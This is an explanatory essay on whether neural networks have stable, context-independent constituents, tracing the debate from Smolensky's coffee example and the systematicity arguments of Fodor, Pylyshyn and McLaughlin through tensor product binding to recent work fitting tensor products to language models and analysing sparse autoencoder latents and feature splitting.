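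Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, quotes a related objection from Fodor and McLaughlin. They say Smolensky can wire a network that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but he could just as well wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Guarini replies that this is true of connectionist networks in general but not of every particular design, since some designs guarantee both aRb and bRa. This is a good reply when there is a specific design, but the coffee example doesn't have one, because Smolensky lists features without giving a procedure for producing the pattern for a new combination.

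The coffee vectors meet one classical requirement, that a constituent be physically present whenever the whole is. All five units for coffee are among the six active for the cup with coffee. But a different set of units represents coffee in the can.

### Whether the microfeatures are context-free

Lormand can give the coffee vectors fixed meanings because each unit has a fixed meaning. *Hot liquid* means hot liquid whether the liquid is in a cup or a bucket. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, questioned that assumption in their commentary. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they first took Smolensky to be proposing a language of thought with smaller symbols. On a second reading, they decided that his units need not stand for context-free features.

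Their textual evidence is weak. They cite Smolensky's remark that the units' activities change across contexts, but a unit can change its activity without changing its meaning, as the porcelain unit does when it switches off for coffee in a can. Their account of how a unit could fail to be context-free is more useful. A hidden unit at a given level of activity represents the set of all inputs to the network that produce that level. It stands for a context-free feature only if some elements of the input make no difference to it.

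For example, suppose a network has three inputs, *hot*, *liquid* and *porcelain*, each of which is on or off. One hidden unit is active whenever *hot* and *liquid* are both on. The *porcelain* input doesn't affect it, so this unit represents hot liquid in any container. Another hidden unit is active whenever at least two of the three inputs are on. It responds to hot liquid in a bucket, cold milk in a china cup, a hot, empty china cup, and hot coffee in a china cup. Each input affects this unit in some situations, so we cannot set any of them aside as context. The unit represents a definite set of situations, but not a feature that a liquid or a cup could have by itself.

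Smolensky largely agreed, writing in his response that the features networks develop on their hidden units tend to be much less context-free than the coffee example suggests. The philosopher William Lycan had offered "roundness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness" as an example of a low-level feature, and Smolensky expected the typical one to be more obscure still. He concluded that single units affect one another by simple rules but have messy meanings, while whole patterns have clearer meanings but no simple and exact rules for how they interact.

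This concession affects Lormand's reading too. He claims that his argument also covers features that have no name in English, as long as they can be joined with "and". We can do this with the two-out-of-three unit by taking the situations that activate both it and some other unit. The conjunction picks out the same set each time, so in that sense its meaning is fixed. But it is a set of whole situations, which doesn't separate the cup from the coffee. Lormand's reading would therefore preserve context-independence without preserving constituents, since no part of the pattern would stand for a part of what the whole represents.

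### Choosing a mapping by stipulation

In another commentary, Dietrich and Fields asked why a theorist should have to discover what patterns mean instead of stipulating it, as computer scientists routinely do for the states of a machine. Why not declare that each of the four coffee vectors means *coffee*? With such a mapping and an exact description of how the units affect one another, one could calculate the network's behavior at the level of concepts to any desired precision. They concluded that Smolensky must be implicitly denying that any fixed mapping from patterns to concepts is possible.

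Smolensky replied that they had overlooked the word "tractable" in his claim. The question was whether any exact description in terms of concepts is simple enough to help scientists build models, make predictions and explain behaviour. He had not denied that such descriptions exist in principle. He added in passing that the whole point of the coffee example was that the mapping from patterns to concepts is imprecise.

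We can stipulate that four vectors represent *coffee*, and the list will be correct by definition, but it won't cover new cases such as iced coffee in a glass. For those we need a rule, and a rule can be wrong. For example, the sum of the units for burnt odour and hanging beans fits all four coffee vectors perfectly, but it would miss iced coffee that has no smell. Linear probes are also rules of this kind. The researcher chooses the concept and the labelled examples, but the probe can still fail in contexts that those examples don't include.

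### Elman's word-prediction network

These arguments all concern features that Smolensky wrote down himself. Clark's book, *Associative Engines*, adds a network that learned its own features. Clark lists three properties that make connectionist models attractive: they store many items in the same weights, they acquire new representational abilities through learning, and they have "intrinsic context sensitivity". He uses the last term to mean that a network may have no single way to represent a component of a complex pattern. Smolensky's coffee example is the standard illustration, but Stich describes a network by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman as a more extreme case.

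Elman's network receives a sequence of words, one at a time, and predicts the next word. A set of context units records how the hidden layer responded to earlier words, and the hidden layer receives this record together with the current word. The hidden vector for "coffee" therefore depends on the words before it. Clark concludes that every occurrence of a word has its own internal representation.

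This is stronger evidence than the coffee example in one respect, because nobody told the network which features to use. But the vectors for each occurrence can differ even if the part for coffee stays the same. Suppose a much simpler network has three hidden units, and each new hidden vector is the vector for the current word plus half of the previous hidden vector. Let "drink" be (1, 0, 0), "grow" be (0, 1, 0) and "coffee" be (0, 0, 1). After "drink coffee" the hidden vector is (0.5, 0, 1), and after "grow coffee" it is (0, 0.5, 1). The two vectors differ, with a cosine of 0.8, but "coffee" contributes (0, 0, 1) to both, so the interaction term is zero.

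A network that predicts the next word must keep some record of the previous ones, so we should expect its hidden vectors to vary with context even if each word makes a constant contribution. Unlike the toy network, Elman's hidden units do not simply add up their inputs, so real interactions are quite possible. Finding them would require removing what the earlier words contribute and checking whether the remainder still varies. The same caution applies to the transformer, where each layer adds information to a token's vector.

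### Where stability could lie

A trained network might have a stable vector for coffee itself, either because the interaction term is zero or because every coffee pattern contains a common marker. Or, as Lormand reads Smolensky's example, it might have stable vectors only for finer things, like hot liquid and roasted beans, with a different selection active in each context. If most of the network's features resemble the two-out-of-three unit, it might have no stable vectors at either level.

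The answer could vary between concepts, and between layers of the same network, since a later layer can respond in the same way to patterns that differ in an earlier one. A researcher who finds several vectors for coffee in a network can't tell from this alone whether they are really context-dependent. She would have to check whether each vector keeps its meaning in new contexts, and whether there is also a direction that picks out coffee in every context.

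## Tensor products: a stable constituent that is recoverable but not present

In Smolensky's second proposal, a network can represent coffee with different patterns in different situations, yet a later layer can recover the same coffee vector every time. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The string *aba*, for example, has *a* in the first position, *b* in the second and *a* in the third. Each role and filler has its own vector. The network combines each filler's vector with its role's vector, which Smolensky calls binding, and adds up the results.

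### Binding coffee to a role

Binding uses the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector. If both vectors have two entries, the network needs four units to hold the four products.

Let coffee be (1, 3) and cup be (3, 4). Let the role *contents* be (0.6, 0.8) and the role *container* be (0.8, −0.6). Both role vectors have length 1, and they are at right angles. For coffee in the contents role, the four units hold 1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 3 × 0.6 and 3 × 0.8.

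| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee as contents | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Cup as container | 2.4 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Sum | 3 | −1 | 5 | 0 |

The bottom row is the activation vector for a cup with coffee in it. To find out what fills a role, we multiply the sum by that role's vector, which Smolensky calls unbinding. Units 1 and 2 give the filler's first entry, and units 3 and 4 give its second. For the contents role:

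3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

The result is (1, 3), which is exactly the coffee vector. Multiplying by the container role instead gives (3, 4), the cup.

The roles also encode which object contains the other. Adding the fillers without roles gives (4, 7) whether the coffee is in the cup or the cup is in the coffee. With roles, a cup lying at the bottom of a vat of coffee has the vector (2.6, 1.8, 4.8, 1.4), which differs from the bottom row of the table.

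If the two role vectors were at 60 degrees, multiplying by the contents role would return the coffee vector plus half of the cup vector, (2.5, 5). Smolensky proves that exact recovery is still possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, but we must multiply by a specially computed unbinding vector instead of the role vector.

The simplest roles are (1, 0) for contents and (0, 1) for container. Units 1 and 3 then hold the coffee vector and units 2 and 4 hold the cup vector, like the two fields in the café's order record. Smolensky shows that most earlier connectionist models of structured data are special cases of the tensor product, and many of them keep a separate pool of units for each role. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had one pool for each of seven letter positions, so it had no room for an eighth letter. If the roles are also distributed,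 the network can represent larger structures, but it recovers the fillers gradually less accurately as the structures grow.

### Context-dependence with a rule

In a tensor product, unlike in the coffee example, coffee as contents contributes the same pattern, the top row of the table, whether the container is a cup, a can or a flask. The interaction between contents and container is therefore zero, so we can calculate the vector for coffee in a can from the vectors for coffee in a cup, tea in a cup and tea in a can.

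The pattern does change when the role changes. If someone drops a sugar lump into the coffee, the coffee becomes the container and contributes (0.8, −0.6, 2.4, −1.8). The cosine between this pattern and the one for coffee as contents is 0, so by that measure the two have nothing in common. Yet multiplying each pattern by its own role vector gives (1, 3) both times.

Two vectors for the same concept can therefore have a low cosine for different reasons. In Smolensky's microfeature code, even complete information about coffee in a cup would not let us predict the pattern for coffee on a tree. In a tensor product, we can predict the pattern for coffee in a new role once we know the role's vector, because the same coffee vector is used in every role. In both cases, a method that looks for a separate direction for each recurring pattern would list coffee as contents and coffee as container as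 two features.

### Whether a constituent has to be physically present

Fodor and McLaughlin did not accept the recovered vector as a constituent. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is "tokened whenever the second is tokened", meaning that a physical instance of the part must exist whenever an instance of the whole does. "Mary" meets this condition in "John loves Mary" because nobody can write the sentence without writing "Mary".

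The tensor product does not meet this condition, although the coffee vectors in the microfeature code did. Coffee alone would set unit 4 to 2.4, but the cup contributes −2.4, so the unit is 0. No group of units holds the coffee vector or the top row of the table.

Fodor and McLaughlin impose the condition for a causal reason. They argue that if the coffee vector isn't present, it can't cause anything, so no later process can be sensitive to it. They conclude that a tensor product represents a structure without having one, as a blueprint represents a staircase without having steps.

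A later process could still depend on the coffee. Suppose a later unit has a connection of weight 0.6 from unit 1 and one of weight 0.8 from unit 2. Its input is 1, the first entry of the coffee vector, and it stays at 1 if we replace the cup with any other container. If we replace the coffee with tea, say (2, 1), the input becomes 2. The later unit thus responds only to what is in the contents role, although each of the four earlier units responds to both fillers. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the whole pattern is the cause. Aydede notes that their claim cannot be a logical truth, and that they support it mainly by asking how else a process could respond to structure.

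The philosopher Tim van Gelder agreed with them that such representations don't contain their parts, but he didn't consider this a defect. He distinguished concatenative structure, in which the whole consists of its parts placed together, from merely functional structure, in which reliable procedures build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. In a passage that Aydede quotes, he wrote that the most informative contrast between classicists and connectionists is between these two ways of implementing compositional structure.

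### Chalmers's experiment

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that being able to recover the parts was not enough, because a network that always had to unpack a representation before using it would simply be implementing classical symbol processing. *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) describes his 1990 experiment in which a network transformed sentences without unpacking them.

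Chalmers used a network design by Jordan Pollack rather than tensor products. The network takes in three patterns of 13 units each, passes them through a hidden layer of only 13 units, and learns to reproduce all three at the output. The hidden pattern encodes all three inputs and can itself be an input to another round, so the network can represent nested phrases. Chalmers trained it on 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and on the 125 corresponding passives.

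He then trained a second network on 75 of the 125 pairs to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. When he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, every output decoded to the correct passive. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

A lookup table of the 75 training pairs would have failed on the new sentences, so the second network must have relied on something systematic in the codes. This is good evidence against the claim that processes can respond only to parts that are physically present. The network's own hidden units may still have separated the subject, verb and object in some way.

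The result is also narrower than a score of 100 per cent suggests. Each word filled its slot in 25 of the 125 sentences, so the 75 training sentences almost certainly included every word in every slot where it later appeared. Chalmers had also trained the encoder on all 250 sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that the encoder generalised poorly when he trained it on only a sample. The paper attributes this to the patterns he chose for individual words, and reports 100 per cent generalisation with different ones.

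Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated this kind of model. When an anonymous reviewer asked whether Smolensky could build mechanisms that respond to the parts without making them explicit, they answered that systematic networks might well be possible, but that the task was to explain why minds have to be systematic. Chalmers replied that a human brain wired slightly differently might not be systematic either, but that systematicity is still a law of human psychology. He argued that the important question is whether the right kind of network would develop under any reasonable conditions, and acknowledged that connectionists did not yet have an account of this.

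### Explicitness as a matter of implementation

Aydede thinks both sides attached too much importance to explicit parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition of a classical system has two conditions, and neither requires a complex representation to physically contain its parts. The first is that complex representations are built systematically from simpler ones, with meanings that depend on the parts and their arrangement. The second is that processes are sensitive to this structure.

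He supports this with an analysis of logical notation. A system of logic needs an operation that forms the conjunction of any two sentences and lets us recover them from the result. Writing "&" between the sentences is one such operation, but there are many others. For example, we could number the five atomic sentences of a language 1 to 5 and give the conjunction of sentences *m* and *n* the number 2^m × 3^n. The conjunction of sentences 2 and 3 would then be 4 × 27 = 108. Because 108 has only one prime factorisation, we can recover 2 and 3 as the exponents, although neither digit appears in 108.

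By this reasoning, a tensor-product network whose processes really responded to structure would have a language of thought in a new form. Connectionists could no longer claim to offer a radical alternative, and Fodor and McLaughlin would lose their reason for excluding such networks from the classical camp. The argument seems right about what the original definition requires, but it does not establish whether any network meets the second condition, which Aydede says was still unknown.

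*On being systematically connectionist* observes that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity non-classically. Lormand thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument failed but that their conclusion survived the counterexamples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997) replied to a later version of Smolensky's proposal, in which vectors encode classical trees and the structure of the trees explains compositionality "acausally". Fodor compared this to the offer of a free lunch and dismissed it. The word "acausally" leaves the proposal open to this objection, because it is hard to see how the encoded tree explains anything if it makes no difference to what the network does. If it does make a difference, there is little reason to call the explanation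 acausal. One way to test whether it does is to change one part of an encoded structure in a working network and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

### Fillers and roles in trained networks

Smolensky specified the tensor product mathematically, but in 1990 he doubted that the learning methods of the time were powerful enough for a network to learn such representations of language. In 2019, McCoy and others introduced DISCOVER, a method for testing whether ordinary training produces similar representations. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, and to models that turn sentences into vectors. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, extends the method to large language models.

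The researchers first decide what the fillers and roles in each input are. For a list of letters, the fillers are the letters, and the roles might be positions counted from the left, from the right or from both ends. They then fit filler vectors, role vectors and a linear transformation that together bring the tensor products as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the fitted ones and check whether the network still gives the right output.

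They trained 120 small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. With positions counted from both ends, the fitted vectors gave the right output at least 97 per cent of the time on average for every combination of design and task. A scheme that gave all letters the same role, and so ignored their order, did poorly, but it worked well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, for which the original order is irrelevant. The method's success therefore depends on the choice of roles. Having more roles doesn't always help, since a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the 21 positions counted from both ends.

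The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the input with fitted vectors at every layer. In the best scheme, each token's vector encoded that token and all earlier ones, in roles specific to the task, such as *subject noun* or *object adjective*. With the fitted vectors, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on all six tasks.

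### Editing one constituent

To test whether GPT-OSS uses this structure, McCoy and colleagues edited single constituents. For example, the model might read "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and be told to put it into the present tense. The researchers subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as object adjective and added the one for "polite" as subject adjective. The model then usually answered as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended output 90 per cent of the time on average, including 98 per cent for moving an adjective and 89 per cent for moving a prepositional phrase.

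With changes only to the vectors at the edited word's own position, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less well. So the model seems to keep a word's identity mostly at that word's position and to spread information about structure over many positions.

These results are the best answer so far to Fodor and McLaughlin's charge. An edit changes every number in the vector, and the method doesn't assume that any particular units hold "polite", yet the output changes as it would if the word had moved. Insisting that only the whole vector causes the output would rule out any experimental evidence in favour of a representation of this kind. The demand for physical presence would then be a matter of definition, and Aydede's argument would apply to it.

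### New pairings of filler and role

The fit could be good even if the network follows no rule. The network might have a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing, such as C in third place and C in fourth place, and the fitting procedure could have matched each one individually. To test this, the researchers withheld certain pairings when fitting the tensor products, then tested the fit on inputs that contained them. If the pairings had unrelated vectors, the best strategy would be to assign the unfamiliar letters to the remaining places at random, which succeeds one time in six with three such letters. The fitted vectors did considerably better than chance in nearly every case, except for GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one type of small network on the interleaving task.

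The most direct evidence on context-dependence is that the vector for a word or letter changes with its role according to a rule, which also holds for pairings of words or letters with roles that the researchers had not used to find the rule.

The networks themselves had been trained on these pairings, so the test doesn't show that they can handle new combinations. Other researchers have found that networks often cannot. For example, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn compositional vectors only for the combinations in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that such a network has the right kind of representation but is still not guaranteed to be systematic.

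### How close the fit is

Zhang and McCoy found that tensor products accounted for an average of 94 per cent of the variation in the vectors (an R² of 0.94) of small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of numbers. When the fitted vectors replaced the originals, the networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. The variation that the fit missed therefore hardly mattered to the rest of the network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to allow physical variation of this sort. For sentences like "the actor will see the chef", the R² was above 0.9 in three models built to produce sentence vectors, but was reported only as above 0.6 in three language models. The unexplained variation might be information about other things, noise, or a real interaction between the words.

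They also checked for an interaction directly, without using the fit. For the recurrent networks, they calculated a fourth vector from three others, as in the calculation for coffee in a can, and the nearest actual vector was the correct one 99.2 per cent of the time. In ModernBERT, one of the sentence-vector models, making the same change of subject in different sentences gave similar but not identical shifts, with an average cosine of 0.89.

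McCoy and colleagues take such imperfections to support Smolensky's old view that networks only approximate symbol systems. Their most interesting evidence comes from complex sentences. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produces at the full stop. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the model's own vectors from a middle layer and 96 per cent of the time with the fitted vectors, as if the fit had removed noise from an exact structure. The failed edits are weaker evidence, because a poor choice of roles would also make edits fail.

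In both papers, the researchers already knew which fillers and roles to expect. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues also fitted separate tensor products for each task and each layer. Within one task, a single vector represents "polite" in several grammatical roles, but nobody compared it with the vector for "polite" in another task. A network could use the same vector for coffee as subject and as object, but a different one when the text is about coffee as a crop.

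## How a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features

McCoy and colleagues had to decide which words and roles each text contained before they could fit their tensor products. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require those decisions. Researchers train it on a very large number of activation vectors from a language model, and it learns a set of directions so that it can rebuild each vector from only a few of them. The researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for. If a direction stood for coffee in every context, it could be the stable constituent that Smolensky's example lacked.

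### From activation to latents and back

An SAE takes as input the activation vector of one token at one place in the model. It does not receive the text or the vectors of neighbouring tokens. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for three places in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models: the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to.

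An encoder turns the activation vector v into a list z of latent activations:

z = σ(Ev + b)

The encoder projects v onto each row of the matrix E and adjusts the result by a number from b, which gives one score per latent. The nonlinearity σ then sets most of the scores to zero. A decoder uses the remaining ones to build a reconstruction v̂:

v̂ = a + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here a is a constant vector and each d is the decoder direction of one latent. McDougall and colleagues call what the SAE has learned "latents" to distinguish it from the features the model itself may use.

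For example, an SAE with three latents could receive the activation vector (2, 0.5). Its encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and a and b are zero. The scores are 2, 0.5 and 2 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −1.6. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative scores with zero, which leaves activations of 2, 0.5 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2, 0.5), which is the original vector.

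Because there are more latents than dimensions, other combinations also give (2, 0.5). One has latent activations of 2.6, 1.3 and 1, but it uses all three latents. Training favours the first combination because it is sparser.

### The loss and the number of active latents

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to that error. In the original design, the penalty is the sum of the latent activations, known as the L1 penalty. Barez and colleagues explain that counting the active latents instead would give training no useful signal, because the count stays the same when an activation changes slightly. They also explain that researchers keep every decoder direction at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could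 halve the penalty by halving its activations and doubling the length of its directions, without making anything sparser.

The L1 penalty has the side effect of making activations too small. Suppose a latent needs an activation of 2 to rebuild a vector exactly. The loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest when z = 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.4 the activation is only 1.8. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this by enforcing sparsity in other ways:

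| Version | How it enforces sparsity | Activations in the example | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative scores to zero and uses the L1 penalty | 2, 0.5, 0 | (2, 0.5) |
| TopK | Keeps only the k highest scores (here k = 1) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent (here 0.6) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |

The number of active latents is called L0, and researchers usually report its average over many tokens. JumpReLU SAEs can use L0 as the penalty and train with an approximate gradient, because L0 has no useful gradient of its own. In the example, using two latents gives a loss of 2λ, while using one gives 0.25 + λ. The second latent lowers the loss only if λ is below 0.25, so the researcher's choice of λ partly determines whether a weak feature appears in the SAE's description.

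To measure reconstruction error, McDougall and colleagues divide the SAE's squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation vector. They also replace the original vectors in the language model with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

### Dictionary width and the SAEs in use

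The width of a dictionary is its number of latents. Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025 (Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025), consists mainly of JumpReLU dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs have widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents TopK SAEs for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Those for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 latents for vectors with 4,096 entries, and at most 50 or 100 latents are active at once. *DECODE* (2026) gives the usual range of widths as 16,384 to 262,144.

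Researchers also use transcoders, which have the same kind of dictionary but predict an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses public transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions much larger dictionaries, one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of the latter are ever active. Researchers choose a dictionary's width, so it does not tell us how many features a model has. The paper also describes an SAE that used 593 latents near a single direction, even though scrambling the activations along that direction barely changed the model's output. A second SAE, trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations, used only two latents there.

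### One fixed direction per latent

A latent's decoder direction is the same for every token, and only its activation varies. A single latent can therefore represent coffee exactly if coffee's contribution always has the same direction. If that direction changes slightly when the coffee is in a can, the latent's direction cannot change with it. The SAE must then use extra latents, use a latent that fires in some contexts but not in others, or reconstruct the activation less accurately.

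Suppose that coffee contributes (1, 0) in a cup and (0.8, 0.6) in a can. The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, the same as for hot coffee in the two containers with Smolensky's features. Four possible dictionaries would represent them as follows:

| Latents for coffee | Squared error in cup | Squared error in can | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the cup direction | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |
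| One, halfway between the two directions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| One for each container | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One for the shared part and one for each context part | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The dictionary with one latent for each container has the lowest loss whatever the value of λ. The penalty depends on how many latents are active for a token, not on how many the dictionary contains. The last dictionary would be more helpful to someone looking for a constituent, since one of its latents is active for coffee in both containers, but it needs two active latents for each token. So if the dictionary is large enough, training favours separate latents for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can, even though the shared part accounts for 90 per cent of the vectors' squared length.

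With the first dictionary, the latent scores 0.8 on the can, so a JumpReLU threshold of 0.85 would set it to zero. Even if the latent fires, it captures only (0.8, 0) of the coffee vector and leaves (0, 0.6) as error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the reconstruction error when editing a latent, so that the effect of the edit is not mixed up with the effect of deleting the error. But if we switch off the coffee latent this way, (0, 0.6) stays in the model, and a later layer may still respond to it as coffee.

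We can't infer context-dependence in the network from these signs alone. Suppose coffee always contributes (1, 0) and the cup always contributes (0, 1). A dictionary can represent the pair with two latents, or with one latent in the direction (1, 1). That single latent would be specific to coffee in cups, even though coffee's own vector never changes. Tensor products would also lead to several coffee latents, one for each role.

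A latent can also be zero for reasons unrelated to its concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a TopK SAE sets a latent to zero whenever k others have higher scores. It could therefore zero a coffee latent in a complicated passage even if that latent's score stayed the same. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks whether strange behaviour in an SAE reflects the network or a distortion by the SAE, and derives several well-known oddities from the training objective alone.

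The vectors contain a great deal of context. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's vector using the vectors of the 500 tokens before it. This could be true even if coffee always made the same contribution, as with Elman's network. But this dependence on earlier tokens fits badly with SAE training, which treats the latents at each token as independent of those at other tokens. Lubana and colleagues also found that activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, whereas a TopK SAE uses the same number of active latents, k, throughout. They prove that an SAE with too few active latents for the number of dimensions must switch between different sets of latents for neighbouring vectors to keep its error low.

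### Learned latents and hand-picked microfeatures

An SAE represents an activation vector as a few active features out of a longer list, much as Smolensky described a cup with coffee by its active properties. But Smolensky picked his properties by hand, and each had its own unit and a meaning from the start. An SAE learns its feature directions in training, and each direction usually involves many units. The features also vary in how strongly they activate, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

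An SAE may also learn latents at a different level of detail from the network's units. We could train one on vectors of Smolensky's microfeatures, from scenes in which coffee is always in a porcelain cup. The five coffee units would switch on together, so the SAE could represent them with a single latent that has equal weights on all five. This latent would be the pattern that Smolensky called coffee in the context of a cup. If we added scenes with cups of tea, which activate the same units except *burnt odour*, the SAE could learn a separate latent for tea. It would then have no latent for hot liquid in general, although the network has a unit for it. The latents depend on which properties occur together in the training data as well as on how the network encodes them.

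### How latents get their labels

After training, a latent is only a numbered entry in a dictionary. To label it, researchers run the SAE on a large body of text, collect passages that strongly activate the latent, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can then test the description. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the procedure of the SAEBench benchmark, in which a language model reads the description and new passages, some that activate the latent and a random selection that do not. The label's score is based on how well the model predicts which passages activate the latent.

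Labels can still be wrong, much as Lormand thought Smolensky's label "coffee" was wrong for a pattern that responds to hot brown liquid. Neuronpedia, a website for looking up latents, described one latent as responding to web development instructions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written to fit this description did not activate the latent, and that it actually responded to the programming language Dart. Another latent had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

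Overly broad labels can score well in tests because, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the scores depend too heavily on whether a description covers the passages that activate the latent, and less on whether the latent responds to everything the description covers. If a latent responds to passages about the programming language Dart, the label "programming" would separate those passages from random text almost as well as "Dart" would.

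This weakness can hide a latent's failures to fire. Suppose 1,000 passages mention coffee, 600 about cafés and 400 about farming, and a latent fires on all the café passages and none of the farming ones. Its strongest examples all come from cafés, and a language model might reasonably label it "coffee". The test is unlikely to expose the mistake, because a random sample of passages on which the latent doesn't fire will rarely include one about coffee farming. Someone who used the latent to find mentions of coffee would miss 40 per cent of them.

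Including weaker activations gives a fuller picture of a latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that the strongest examples are easier to interpret, with accuracy up to 20 per cent higher than for the weakest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases its descriptions on the strongest passages and on passages from every quarter of a latent's range of nonzero activations. All of these passages activate the latent, so they cannot show where it is inactive. The paper's tests are more useful for that because they include passages where the latent is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active. If a second latent covered coffee farming, its passages might appear in those tests.

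Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a latent's label weak evidence if it is based only on selected examples that activate the latent. They also warn that an inactive latent doesn't mean the information is absent from the network, since other latents may carry it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested directly for missed firings. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, without a label for the latent, and had the model write ten similar passages. They then counted how many of these activated the latent. Of the latents they tested in a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from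 its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

Most well-labelled latents passed, but those in wider dictionaries did worse. On average, latents fired on 92 to 94 per cent of the new passages at a width of about 65,000, and on 85 to 87 per cent at about 1 million. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that needed a long stretch of text to fire, so a typical latent may do worse than these figures. Their method also writes new passages that resemble the old ones, so it would give the café latent a high score after testing it on more passages about cafés and none about coffee farms.

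## Feature splitting and context-specific features

Feature splitting is the replacement of one SAE latent by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, if a latent fires on coffee in text about cafés but not farms, a wider dictionary may have a second latent for coffee on farms, while a narrower one may have a single latent for both. Some of the new latents are context-specific: they fire on a word or concept only in one kind of text. A list of such latents closely resembles Smolensky's list of coffee vectors.

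### How to detect a split

Researchers look for splits by training SAEs of increasing width on activations from the same place in the same model. They then have to match the latents of each dictionary with those of the next, because the latents in each dictionary are numbered arbitrarily.

One way to find feature splits is to compare decoder directions. If several latents in the wide dictionary have high cosine similarity with the same latent in the narrow dictionary, they are candidates for a split. Another way is to compare the inputs on which the latents fire, which fits the proposal by Zhang and colleagues to define a concept as a set of inputs. In a clean split, each new latent fires on some of the old latent's inputs, and together the new latents cover all of them.

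The second method can give a low similarity when a new latent is much rarer than the old one, even if the new latent never fires without the old one. Suppose that a general latent fires on 100 tokens and a specific latent fires on four of these, both always with an activation of 1. If we write each latent's activations as a vector with one entry per token, the cosine between the two vectors is 4/√(100 × 4) = 0.2.

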